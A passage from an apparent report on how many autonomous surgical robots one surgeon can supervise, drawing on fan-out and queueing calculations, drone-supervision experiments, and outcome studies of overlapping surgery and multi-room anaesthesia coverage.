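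Simulator drills can give surgeons practice at rare events that they don't get from ordinary cases. The driving studies suggest that even one previous takeover makes people faster at the next, at least within the same experiment. Researchers have also found that people check automation more carefully if it has failed during their training, although none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used such training. A surgical drill should therefore start in the middle of an operation, with instruments already holding tissue and no explanation of what has gone wrong. In some drills, the detector should fail to raise an alarm. The evidence supports using drills to make surgeons respond faster and be more suspicious of automation, but it doesn't show that drills reduce harm to patients.

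Asking the supervisor questions is easier to implement but has less direct evidence behind it. Train drivers have to press a button at intervals to show that they are awake, but they can learn to do this without thinking. A better check would be a question that requires the surgeon to look and interpret, such as which structure the left instrument is holding or what the robot will do next. If the surgeon answers wrongly, the robot could stop at the next safe point. The 1995 route-planning experiment supports the general idea, because people who kept some decisions understood more than those who only watched, but it did not test questions that interrupt someone already dealing with another patient.

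Shorter watches might also help, since much of the decline in attention comes in the first half-hour. Two surgeons could alternate between supervising and operating by hand, which would give both regular practice. But each change of supervisor would need a briefing, and the incoming surgeon would know less about the patients than the outgoing one.

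## How many robots one surgeon can cover

A surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time. The number of robots one surgeon can cover depends mainly on how long each robot works alone and how much time the surgeon spends on it when it needs help. A simple formula estimates the number from these two times, but the estimate is nearly always too high because it leaves out the time robots spend waiting for the surgeon.

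### Fan-out

Suppose each robot works alone for 10 minutes on average and then needs the surgeon for 2. During one robot's 10 minutes, the surgeon has time to help five others. With the first robot, that makes six. Engineers call this number the fan-out:

fan-out = (time working alone + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6

The idea comes from computer scientists at Brigham Young University. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by how long it can be neglected, and used fan-out as one measure of how much attention it demands. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood calculated fan-out as the time a robot stays active after a command divided by the interaction time. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues wrote it as one plus the time a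 robot is left alone divided by the interaction time, which is equivalent to the formula above.

The two versions give the same number of robots if the job continues while the person deals with the robot, as when a surgeon takes the instruments and keeps operating. If the robot stands still while the surgeon decides what to tell it, Olsen and Wood's version gives five robots instead of six.

Crandall and colleagues presented fan-out as an upper limit for identical robots that do not depend on one another. For a mixed group, they checked whether each robot could work alone long enough for the person to help all the others. For example, a surgeon might have two gallbladder robots that each need 2 minutes of help and a cataract robot that can work alone for only 3 minutes. Helping both gallbladder robots takes 4 minutes, so the surgeon cannot cover all three robots, however long the gallbladder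 robots can work alone.

How long a robot can be left alone also depends on the standard it has to meet. Crandall and colleagues define this time as how long the robot can run before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. If a hospital sets a higher threshold, the same robot can be left alone for less time, and the fan-out is lower.

Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts. For a surgeon, these would be choosing which patient to help, working out what has happened, deciding what to do, and doing it. The first two are likely to take longer as the number of robots grows, so a trial with one robot would probably underestimate the interaction time with four robots.

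The researchers also had trouble measuring how long a robot could be left alone. At first they let simulated robots run unattended until they got stuck, but operators never waited that long. Operators redirected a robot early when they saw trouble ahead, or gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it. Surgeons would probably do the same near a bile duct, so bench tests are likely to overstate how long they would leave a robot alone. Perkins (2025) similarly argues in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that older fan-out models are too optimistic because their variables do not separate what the robot can do from how people behave.

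### Queues and unnoticed problems

A fan-out of six leaves the surgeon no spare time, because six robots that each need 2 minutes in every 12 would fill all 12. This would work only if each robot needed help exactly when the surgeon finished with the previous one. In practice, some requests come close together, so robots have to wait.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula:

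fan-out = time working alone ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Robots wait in a queue while the person helps another robot. They also wait when the person has not noticed that they need help.

Cummings and Mitchell measured both delays in 12 people, most with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones followed planned routes by themselves, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table of text. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

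The drones lost far more time to unnoticed problems than to queues. Recorded waits averaged 264 seconds for unnoticed problems and 35 seconds for queues. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only if the participant was not busy with anything else, so a shortage of time did not cause these delays.

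Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software, with the smallest cut for the most automated version. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But they suggest that the number of robots a surgeon can cover could depend as much on how quickly someone notices trouble as on how quickly the surgeon deals with it.

### How many robots people have managed in experiments

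*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed experiments in which one person controlled several military vehicles. The table combines some of its examples with Olsen and Wood's robots, which searched a simulated maze, and *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on building inspection.

| Simulated robots | What the person did | How many one person managed |
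|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk missiles | Redirected missiles that flew themselves | Up to 12 |
| Munitions that search for targets together | Set overall goals | Up to 8 |
| Combat drones | Changed plans and managed attacks | About 5 |
| Small reconnaissance drones | Handled navigation and the camera, with automated help | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Maze-searching robots | Dragged each robot's goal across a map | About 1 to 9 |
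| Building-inspection drones | Relaunched and rerouted drones, and sometimes flew one | 5 to 10 |

As Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out, these studies are hard to compare because they define control differently and their machines had different degrees of autonomy. Still, people managed the most vehicles when they only set goals and the fewest when they had to steer. A surgeon who may have to take over the instruments is closer to the operator of one or two reconnaissance drones than to the operator of 12 missiles.

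In Olsen and Wood's experiment, the number of robots a person could keep active depended heavily on the robots and their surroundings, even when the controls stayed the same. Eight people raced to find ten targets, with 18 robots available and prizes for the fastest. They kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way round. With fewer obstacles, the average for the robots that could plan rose to 9.1. Likewise, a surgeon could probably cover more robots when the patients' gallbladders are healthy than when they are scarred.

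Making the robots faster lowered their fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once. One type had a fan-out of 4.4 at its lowest speed and 1.6 at five times that speed, because a faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner. A faster surgical robot would also reach its next difficulty sooner. It might save operating time but reduce the number of robots a surgeon can cover.

The answer also depends on how success is measured. In *FleetScape*, six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in seven-minute missions. Xu and colleagues first calculated the fan-out, which is the number of drones one pilot can handle. Each drone needed the pilot about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. During the missions, the researchers also paused the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

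| Drones | Inspection points covered, all drones | Awareness of drone safety, from 0 to 1 | Workload, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 198 | 0.86 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 382 | 0.63 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 482 | 0.61 | 6.3 |

Going from 5 drones to 10 almost doubled the work done, but the pilots became much less aware of which drones were in trouble and why, which output figures alone would not have shown. Going from 10 to 15 added less, perhaps partly because the site had only 532 inspection points and few were left to inspect. Six pilots are too few for precise figures, and nobody's safety was at stake. Xu and colleagues describe 10.6 drones as an upper limit and 5 to 10 as the practical range. One licensed pilot said that in the real world, "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it".

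This is a reason for a surgical trial to measure what the surgeon knows about each patient as well as how many operations are completed. If complications are uncommon, the surgeon's awareness could fall long before enough patients were injured for anyone to notice a difference.

Quality also fell in some of the military experiments. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe one with four, six and eight combat drones. People got used to approving the drones' proposals, which were usually correct, and attacked more things that were not targets. The designers settled on four drones. The review's estimate of five combat drones also depends on the pace of the mission. People did well with any version of the software when little was happening, but their performance dropped at busy times.

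Researchers often use about 70 percent as a limit on utilisation, the share of the supervisor's time spent dealing with robots that need help. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including the Tomahawk experiment, in which performance worsened significantly above that level. The limit comes largely from studies of people using simulated military controls, so it is a reasonable starting point for surgery but not an established threshold. A surgeon who has to make a hard decision every few minutes might need more spare time.

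### A queue with two to six robots

The example of robots that work alone for 10 minutes and then need 2 minutes of help shows how quickly waits build up. The standard queueing theory model for this is often described as one mechanic looking after several machines. It assumes that the surgeon attends to patients in the order their robots request help, and that both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones are rare. A robot is then equally likely to need help in the next minute however long it has been working.

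The calculation for four robots goes as follows:

1. Start with the number 1. For the first robot, multiply it by 1 × 2/10 and add 1, which gives 1.2. For the second, multiply the result by 2 × 2/10 and add 1, which gives 1.48. The third robot gives 1.888 and the fourth 2.51.
2. The surgeon is free for 1 ÷ 2.51 = 40 percent of the time, so utilisation is 60 percent.
3. Each request takes 2 minutes, so a surgeon who is busy 60 percent of the time finishes one every 3.3 minutes on average. With four robots, each one gets help about every 13.3 minutes.
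4. Of those 13.3 minutes, the robot works alone for 10 and has the surgeon's help for 2. It spends the other 1.3 waiting.

| Robots | Utilisation | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 1 minute | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.3 minutes | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 minutes | 21% | 4% |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 33% | 8% |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 minutes | 46% | 13% |
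| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 58% | 21% |

When a hospital goes from four robots to six, the average number working alone at any moment rises only from three to four. Its patients also wait more than twice as long.

If utilisation is limited to 70 percent, the surgeon could cover at most four robots. Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives the same answer. With the 1.3-minute wait for four robots, it gives 10 ÷ (2 + 1.3) + 1 = 4.0. With the 2.8-minute wait for six, it gives only 3.1. If the surgeon also takes a minute to notice each problem, the result for four robots falls to 3.3, so the surgeon could cover only three. Checking false alarms took a fifth of the surgeon's time with four robots in the earlier example, which would raise utilisation from 60 to roughly 80 percent.

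### Why the longest waits matter most

The mean wait is a poor guide to danger because immediate help for one patient does not make up for harm to another who has to wait. With four robots, 53 percent of requests get help at once, and the other 47 percent wait 2.8 minutes on average. A patient whose gallbladder is undisturbed can usually wait that long, but a bleeding patient loses more blood with every minute.

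As robots are added, long waits also increase much faster than the mean wait. Over an eight-hour day of continuous work, about one request would wait more than 5 minutes with two robots, 11 with four and 42 with six. Most of these would be routine questions, but if the surgeon takes requests strictly in order, an emergency is as likely to have a long wait as any other request.

Robot researchers often report averages because their robots can usually wait without harm. In *Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm practises tasks such as putting a disk on a rod, and a person steps in when it cannot reset the scene. On the most demanding task, the person was needed for 42 seconds in 1,365 seconds of robot work. At that rate, ten robots would keep an operator busy 31 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for the easiest task. These are estimates from one robot,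 since the team did not run ten together. Qiao and colleagues state that the averages do not limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long a robot could wait.

*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) compared 40 runs in which a person guided one robot with 10 runs in which the person guided four in parallel. Working in parallel cut the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25. The system waited only 15 seconds on average for the person, but planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded less often.

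*Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a queue that is closer to a system of hold points. Planning software moves each robot until it reaches a step it can't do, such as fitting one part into another. The robot then waits in a queue for the operator, who controls one robot at a time. In ten minutes, the 15 people in a trial each collected an average of 28.7 successful demonstrations of making coffee, compared with 11.2 when they controlled the robot throughout. Much of that gain could come from the software doing the easy parts. The robots also needed the person only at planned steps, and could hold a coffee pod for as long as necessary while they waited.

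### When several patients need the surgeon at once

A simpler calculation shows how often requests overlap. If each of four operations independently needs the surgeon 15 percent of the time, the possibilities are:

- No patient needs the surgeon: 0.85⁴ = 52 percent of the time.
- Exactly one does: 4 × 0.15 × 0.85³ = 37 percent.
- Two or more do: the remaining 11 percent, or about 53 minutes in an eight-hour day.

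Even this is optimistic because it assumes that every patient gets help immediately. If the surgeon is busy, the second patient has to wait, which leaves more time for a third to need help too. In the queue with four robots, each would need help a sixth of the time if nobody had to wait. From that figure, the simple calculation predicts that two or more patients will need the surgeon at once 13 percent of the time, but in the queue this happens 28 percent of the time.

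The other weak assumption is that the robots stop independently of one another. Four robots in one hospital would probably share software, a network and a power supply. If a software update makes them misidentify tissue under a certain light, all four could stop within minutes. A power cut would stop them all at once. Smaller shared causes, such as a faulty batch of clips or a surgeon scheduling all the difficult patients for one afternoon, could have a similar effect.

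Shared causes make it much more likely that all four patients will need the surgeon at once, but they hardly change the chance that at least two will. If the patients' needs were independent, all four would need the surgeon only 0.05 percent of the time, or about 15 seconds a day. If shared faults made all four need the surgeon for another 1 percent of the time, that figure would rise about twentyfold, while the chance that two or more need the surgeon would rise only from 11 to 12 percent. When all four need the surgeon for 2 minutes each, the last patient waits 6 minutes.

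### Staggered starts, priority rules and a second surgeon

A hospital can stagger operations so that their hold points don't coincide. Suppose each operation lasts 20 minutes and has one hold point that takes the surgeon 3 minutes, or 15 percent of the operation. If four operations start together, the last patient waits 9 minutes. If they start 5 minutes apart, nobody waits, and the surgeon has 2 minutes to spare between patients. If one operation runs more than 2 minutes late, the next patient may have to wait.

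Staggering does not prevent overlaps caused by unexpected events. If two-thirds of the 15 percent is for hold points that never overlap and the rest comes at random, two or more patients still need the surgeon at once about 7 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent without staggering. Qiao and colleagues also suggest staggering their robots' work but have not measured the benefit.

Someone other than the supervising surgeon should probably manage the schedule. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software highlighted times when several drones would need attention at once and suggested moving a deadline. Participants focused so much on smoothing out the future schedule that they missed current problems. In the harder sessions, they had longer queues than people whose software showed the same timeline without suggestions.

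A priority rule lets the most urgent patient go first. Xu and colleagues recommend a similar rule for drones, under which a drone with both a low battery and no GPS signal would rank above one with a single minor fault. If all requests take about the same time, the rule moves waiting from urgent patients to less urgent ones without shortening the average wait. This is worthwhile as long as the ranking is right. A detector that misclassifies a slow bleed as a smear on the lens would wrongly put the bleeding patient last.

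The table compares some arrangements using the same 10-minute and 2-minute averages. In the second row, the surgeon finishes with the current patient before going to the emergency, and emergencies are rare enough that two never happen at once.

| Arrangement | Mean wait | Wait over 1 minute | Wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surgeon, four robots, in order of request | 1.3 minutes | 33% | 8% |
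| The same, but emergencies go first (waits for emergencies only) | 0.9 minutes | 29% | 4% |
| Two surgeons share eight robots | 0.6 minutes | 21% | 2% |
| Four robots, with a second surgeon always free to help | 5 seconds | 3% | Under 0.1% |

Putting emergencies first halves the number of very long waits but leaves most of the one-minute waits, because the surgeon is often already busy with another patient. The surgeon could leave that patient at once, but only if the patient's robot can hold safely.

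Having two surgeons share eight robots, instead of covering four each, cuts the mean wait by half. But each surgeon may then have to help any of eight patients and will know less about each one. If this makes every interaction longer, some of the benefit is lost.

A second surgeon who is always free nearly eliminates waiting, but the hospital then has two surgeons for four robots. How much it saves would depend on what other work the backup could do. The backup could easily interrupt paperwork, but not another operation. A second surgeon would also help after a fault that affects several robots, though two surgeons still could not treat four bleeding patients at once.

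### The missing surgical numbers

The 10 minutes, the 2 minutes and the 15 percent are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them for surgical robots that work under one shared supervisor. Ten minutes alone is generous compared with STAR, whose operator had to approve a stitch about every three minutes in live pigs. It could be too short for a robot that performs as well in patients as SRT-H did on the bench. To replace the invented numbers, a hospital would need to know:

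- **How long surgeons leave the robot alone**, at each step and in both easy and difficult patients.
- **How long each interaction takes**, including the time to understand a patient the surgeon has not been watching.
- **How long a problem goes unnoticed**, when the surgeon is busy and when the surgeon is free.
- **How long each patient can safely wait** at each step.
- **How often requests from different robots have a shared cause.**

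A trial with one robot and one surgeon could give first estimates of the safe waiting times and of how long the robot works alone. Measuring the rest would require several robots, probably in a simulator at first.

The hospital would also need to know the full range of interaction times, because a few long interactions can cause serious delays even when the average is short. Suppose 49 requests in 50 take 1.2 minutes, and the other takes 41 because the surgeon has to finish a difficult operation by hand. The average is still 2 minutes. But with four robots, a 41-minute request would occur two or three times in an eight-hour day, and each time the other three patients could wait half an hour. Priority rules and staggered schedules would not prevent these delays, so a hospital where surgeons sometimes have to finish an operation by hand would need a second surgeon nearby.

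## Doctors who already cover several operating rooms

Some doctors already cover several operating rooms, and researchers have tracked their patients' outcomes. In overlapping surgery, one senior surgeon covers two rooms and attends the critical parts of each operation. In anaesthesia, one doctor in the US may direct up to four cases at once. Both arrangements are closer to supervising several surgical robots than supervising drones is, but they have a skilled person in every room. Nobody has measured how long surgical robots would wait for a shared supervisor.

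### How overlapping surgery works

Junior surgeons or trainees open the first patient and prepare for the critical part of the operation. The senior surgeon performs that part, then leaves the juniors to close and walks to a second room, where another team has already started. The surgeon does not have to wait while staff clean a room and bring in the next patient. If the surgeon leaves one patient during a critical part to attend to another, this is concurrent surgery, which national surgical societies have criticised.

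Overlapping surgery became a public controversy in 2015, when the Boston Globe investigated it at Massachusetts General Hospital. That year the hospital fired Dennis Burke, a hip and knee surgeon, for allegedly violating patient confidentiality. He said he was actually fired for raising concerns about colleagues who ran two operations at once. NBC Boston reported that the hospital agreed to pay him $13 million. In 2019 Bobby Jenks, a former baseball pitcher, settled a claim over a spinal operation there for $5.1 million, according to his lawyers (Lubin & Meyer, *$5.1 Million Settlement for Former Red Sox Pitcher Bobby Jenks*, 2019).

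The third settlement, for $14.6 million in 2022, ended a case brought by the anaesthetist Lisa Wollman. According to NBC Boston's *Double-Booked Surgeries at Mass. General Hospital Lead to $14.6 Million Settlement*, she alleged that five orthopaedic surgeons kept patients under anaesthesia longer than necessary while the surgeons moved between rooms. The hospital settled without accepting liability and said it had always complied with the law.

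Agledahl and Pedersen reproduce an account of a 2012 neck operation in which the surgeon went in and out of the room six times because he was also operating on someone else. During the operation, the patient's nerve-monitoring signals faded, and then all muscle responses disappeared. The patient now has weakness in all four limbs and uses a wheelchair. One case can't show that divided attention caused the injury, but a surgeon supervising several robots could likewise get a warning from one room while a patient in another still needs attention.

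### What happened to the patients

Sun, Mello and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Overlapping Surgery with Perioperative Outcomes*, compared 66,430 operations at eight centres, including hip and knee replacements, spinal and brain surgery, and heart bypasses. In 8,224 of them, the surgeon had another operation under way for at least an hour, or for the whole operation if it was shorter. After adjustment for other differences, 1.9 percent of patients with overlapping surgery died in hospital and 12.8 percent had complications, compared with 1.6 percent and 11.8 percent of the other patients.

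Either difference could be due to chance. But the confidence interval for deaths runs from 2 fewer to 7 more per 1,000 operations, so the study doesn't rule out an increase large enough to matter to patients. The operations also took longer, 204 minutes instead of 173.

Two groups of patients did clearly worse when surgeries overlapped, according to Harvard Gazette's *Overlapping surgeries mostly safe* (2019). Among patients with a high predicted risk, deaths rose from 4.7 to 5.8 percent and complications from 27.0 to 29.2 percent. Among heart bypass patients, deaths rose from 2.2 to 4 percent. These results support David Chang's idea of assigning routine patients to the robots, though preoperative scores would still assign them some difficult ones.

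Sun and colleagues used start and end times from an anaesthesia registry to compare each surgeon's overlapping operations with the same surgeon's other operations. This comparison strengthens the study. Without it, overlap could have looked safe simply because the best surgeons did more of it. However, the researchers followed patients only until discharge, which is a weakness.

A Canadian study with a year of follow-up found more harm. In *Association of Overlapping Surgery With Increased Risk for Complications Following Hip Surgery*, Ravi, Pincus and colleagues (2018) looked at Ontario operations that overlapped by more than 30 minutes, including 960 for broken hips and 1,560 hip replacements for arthritis. They matched these with non-overlapping operations by age, sex, surgeon and hospital, then counted infections, dislocations and repeat operations.

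For broken hips, the complication rate was 10.4 percent when the surgeon's operations overlapped and 6.4 percent when they didn't, according to a summary by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation. For planned hip replacements, the rates were 2.3 and 1.4 percent. Each additional 10 minutes of overlap was associated with 7 percent higher odds of a complication in broken-hip operations. If that pattern holds for longer overlaps, an extra hour would be associated with about 50 percent higher odds (1.07⁶ ≈ 1.5).

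The link between longer overlap and complications makes it more likely that overlap itself caused some of the harm, but doesn't prove it. A difficult operation takes longer, so it has more time to overlap with another, and the difficulty could be what causes the complications.

Ravi and colleagues suggest that less experienced surgeons may have contributed, for example by closing wounds badly. Poor closure slows healing and lets in infection, which can lead to a second operation. Yet a list of critical steps may leave out closure, since only 19 percent of respondents in the survey of surgeons who reconstruct knee ligaments thought it needed their direct supervision. A hospital that gives a robot all the steps surgeons consider routine should follow its patients for months, because errors in those steps may not show on the day of surgery.

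### Why the studies disagree

A study of American teaching hospitals seems to contradict the Canadian one. Dy, Osei and colleagues (2018), in *Safety of Overlapping Inpatient Orthopaedic Surgery*, examined 14,135 operations at five centres. Complications followed 1.0 percent of the overlapping operations and 1.8 percent of the others. After adjustment, the odds of a complication were 39 percent lower with overlap.

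It is more likely that surgeons chose healthier patients for overlapping lists than that their absence prevented complications. In Dy and colleagues' data, 71 percent of overlapping operations were elective, compared with 53 percent of the others, and 6 percent were emergencies, compared with 23 percent. Fewer of the patients in overlapping operations were severely ill when they arrived. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but a surgeon who decides against overlap after seeing a patient may be acting on something that no database records.

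The studies also measured different things:

| Study | What counted as overlap | Share of operations | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | At least an hour, or all of a shorter operation | 12% | Until discharge |
| Ravi and colleagues | More than 30 minutes | 2.5 to 3% | One year |
| Dy and colleagues | Any time with two incisions open | 40% | 30 days |

A deep infection or a loose hip may take months to appear, so Ravi and colleagues could find harm that the other two studies would miss. Overlap was also rare in Ontario, so some of the cases there may have been improvised, whereas the American hospitals that overlapped 40 percent of their operations had probably organised their staff around it. However, Dy and colleagues point out that Ravi's study did not adjust for patients' other illnesses.

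None of the three studies shows exactly what the senior surgeon was doing during the overlap. Dy and colleagues report that they could not determine whether the critical parts of two operations had coincided, or how experienced the first assistants were. The studies therefore compare schedules, not the quality of supervision.

Later studies have the same problem. One at a large academic centre matched 8,391 patients who had overlapping surgery to patients who had not, using 11 variables, and found almost no difference in repeat operations or readmissions (OR Manager, *Association of overlapping, nonconcurrent surgery with patient outcomes*, 2019). A study from the University of Alabama at Birmingham grouped 87,426 operations by how much of each one overlapped with another. Deaths in hospital fell as overlap increased (Mathias, *Effect of percentage of overlapping surgery on patient outcomes*,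 2023).

Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, objected that the Alabama researchers had not adjusted for patients' existing illnesses and had included emergencies. They argued that a result in which overlap reduces complications is a sign that the analysis has missed something important. *Do overlapping neurosurgical procedures affect patient outcomes?* (2023) pooled studies of overlap in neurosurgery, and Kim, An and colleagues' *Overlapping surgery in arthroplasty* (2023) did the same for joint replacements. Pooling makes estimates more precise but can't remove a bias that most of the studies share.

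Nobody seems to have randomly assigned patients to overlapping surgery. The first trials of shared robot supervision should assign patients randomly, because surgeons will otherwise pick the easiest patients for the robots, and a simple comparison would then make shared supervision look safer than it is.

### Eight operations either way

Even if overlap is safe, it may not increase the number of operations. Pandit and colleagues argue that two rooms with overlapping lists cannot complete more operations than two rooms with well-planned separate lists. In their example, each operation takes 90 minutes, staff need 30 minutes between patients, and the day runs from 9:00 to 17:00. Under the overlapping schedule, each operation starts 60 minutes after the previous one started in the other room.

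| | Two surgeons, separate lists | One surgeon, overlapping lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in room A | 9:00, 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 | 9:00, 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 |
| Starts in room B | 9:00, 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 | 10:00, 12:00, 14:00, 16:00 |
| Last operation ends | 16:30 | 17:30 |
| Operations in both rooms | 8 | 8 |
| Operations per senior surgeon | 4 | 8 |

The rooms do eight operations with or without overlap because overlap doesn't shorten an operation or the cleanup after it. One room even finishes half an hour late.

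The last row is an addition to their example, and it is the most important one for robots. Pandit and colleagues measure output per room, which is the right measure if a hospital has enough surgeons and too few rooms. If surgeons are scarce, the second room would otherwise stand empty, so covering both rooms lets one surgeon do eight operations instead of four. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to a hospital that wants robots to make up for a shortage of surgeons. They accept one surgeon covering two rooms for weekend sessions where only one surgeon has volunteered, and as a temporary measure in specialties that are short of staff.

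The gain in practice is smaller than double. Pandit and colleagues collected three studies of joint replacement:

| Operation | One surgeon, one room | One surgeon, two overlapping rooms | Two surgeons, two rooms (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder replacement | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Hip and knee replacement | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Knee replacement | 4 | 5 | 8 |

With a second room, each surgeon did 14 to 67 percent more operations, but this was still 17 to 43 percent fewer than two surgeons would have done in the same two rooms. In the hip and knee study, an extra room and its staff added one operation a day.

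Longer operations explain part of the shortfall. In Sun and colleagues' data, overlapping operations took 18 percent longer. If the 90-minute operations in the example also took 18 percent longer, each room would fit three into the day instead of four. The surgeon would then do six operations instead of eight, which is still two more than the four possible with one room.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what robots could add. Suppose one surgeon covers four rooms where robots do the 90-minute operation 41 percent more slowly than a surgeon would, which was the gap between SRT-H and an expert surgeon in bench tests. Each room would handle three operations a day, for a total of 12, while four surgeons in the same rooms would do 16. The hospital would get three times as many operations from one surgeon but a quarter fewer from each room, and it would still need nurses and someone to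 look after the anaesthetic in all four. If those staff are also in short supply, the shortage would shift from surgeons to them.

According to Pandit and colleagues, overlapping operations helps most when each lasts less than two hours, the critical parts take up about half of that time, and the time between patients is long. Cataract surgery meets the first condition and often the last, but a surgeon can overlap operations without a robot. If the operation takes 15 minutes and preparing the room takes another 15, a surgeon with one room can do two operations an hour, while a surgeon who alternates between two rooms can do four and still perform each from start to finish. Anyone who claims that robots would let a cataract surgeon do more cases per hour should compare a surgeon using robots with one who alternates between two rooms.

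### One anaesthetist, up to four patients

Anaesthesia has gone further in sharing a senior doctor across operating rooms. A nurse anaesthetist, an assistant or a trainee stays with each patient throughout, and the anaesthetist comes for the critical moments, especially when the patient goes to sleep and wakes up.

In a 2022 study in JAMA Surgery, Michael Burns and colleagues compared staffing levels using the records of 578,815 matched adults who had major surgery at 23 American hospitals. For each operation, they calculated the average number of cases the anaesthetist was covering at the time, then counted deaths and serious complications within 30 days.

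| Cases the anaesthetist was covering, on average | Deaths or serious complications |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

About 7 more patients per 1,000 were harmed in the last group than in the first. Matching can't remove every difference between busy and quiet anaesthetists, so staffing may not explain the whole increase. If it does, a hospital that chooses four rooms per anaesthetist accepts a small extra risk to each patient so that it can treat more of them.

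The increase is much less steep than the growth in long waits in the queue calculations. That may be because the person in the room deals with most problems before the anaesthetist arrives, so waiting rarely delays help.

However, critical moments in different rooms often overlap. Richard Epstein and Franklin Dexter (2012) used a year of one hospital's records to calculate how often an anaesthetist would have been needed in two places at once, with nobody free to cover. This would have happened at least once somewhere in the hospital on 35 percent of days with two rooms per anaesthetist, and on 99 percent of days with three.

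These are shares of days, not of time, so they don't mean that an anaesthetist covering three rooms is nearly always needed in two at once. Most of the overlapping demands came before 8:00, because hospitals start the day's first operations together and each patient needs the anaesthetist at about the same point. Epstein and Dexter recommended staggered starts or more anaesthetists early in the morning. A surgeon with four robots would face the same problem if all four reached their first hold point together.

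### What happens when one anaesthetist replaces another

A surgeon who takes over from a robot has to understand an operation that is already under way. An anaesthetist does something similar when taking over from a colleague whose shift ends during surgery. These handoffs happen in 2 to 40 percent of operations, depending on the hospital (Sumrall, Oury and Gilly, 2025, *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety Through an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Scheduling System*).

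Several large studies suggest that these handovers are harmful. Jones and colleagues (2018) studied 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario and found one additional death, readmission or major complication for every 15 patients whose anaesthetist changed. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled eight studies and found that a handover was associated with a 44 percent higher risk of death or serious complications.

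That pooled figure is hard to reconcile with the adjusted results the review lists for most of the individual studies. The table gives five of these results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a number above 1 means more harm after a handover.

| Patients | Number | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, non-cardiac surgery, one US hospital | 135,810 | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.10) |
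| Adults, non-cardiac surgery, another US hospital | 121,077 | 1.09 (1.05 to 1.12) |
| Inpatients, US | 140,754 | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.02) |
| Children, US | 78,321 | 0.92 (0.75 to 1.13) |
| Adults, major surgery, Germany (randomised trial) | 1,772 | 0.89 (0.72 to 1.10) |

The German trial, by Melanie Meersch and colleagues, is the only one that assigned handovers at random. This matters because long, complicated operations are more likely both to run past the end of a shift and to cause complications. Of the patients with a handover, 30 percent died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication, compared with 33 percent of patients without a handover. The result is good evidence against a 44 percent increase in risk. It doesn't rule out the 8 or 9 percent increase in odds that the two large American studies found, because its confidence interval extends to a 10 percent increase.

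The study of 140,754 inpatients also looked at short breaks, in which a colleague takes over until the original anaesthetist returns. Patients whose anaesthetist took a break did slightly better, with an odds ratio of 0.93. A rested doctor may notice more, or the colleague may spot something the first one had stopped noticing. This modestly supports letting two surgeons take turns watching robots, although the patients whose anaesthetists took breaks may have differed in other ways.

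Estimates of how much harm a hospital can avoid by reducing handovers depend heavily on which of these studies they are based on. Sumrall and colleagues describe a New Orleans hospital where new scheduling software cut the handover rate from 10.3 to 9.1 percent, or by about 1,070 handovers in 21 months. They report that this prevented 71.5 harmful events, which they calculated by dividing the number of handovers avoided by 15, the figure from Ontario. If the German trial is more accurate, the real number could be zero.

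All these handovers were also easier than one from a robot that has run into a problem. One anaesthetist could explain the case to another, who had the same training and could ask questions. The reason was usually the end of a shift, not a problem with the case. Even so, Zou and colleagues emphasise that the incoming doctor can lose situation awareness, and they recommend a standard format covering the situation, the background, an assessment and a recommendation. A robot could produce the situation and background from its records. The assessment is harder, since a robot that could assess the problem might not need the surgeon's help.

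### The person who stays in the room

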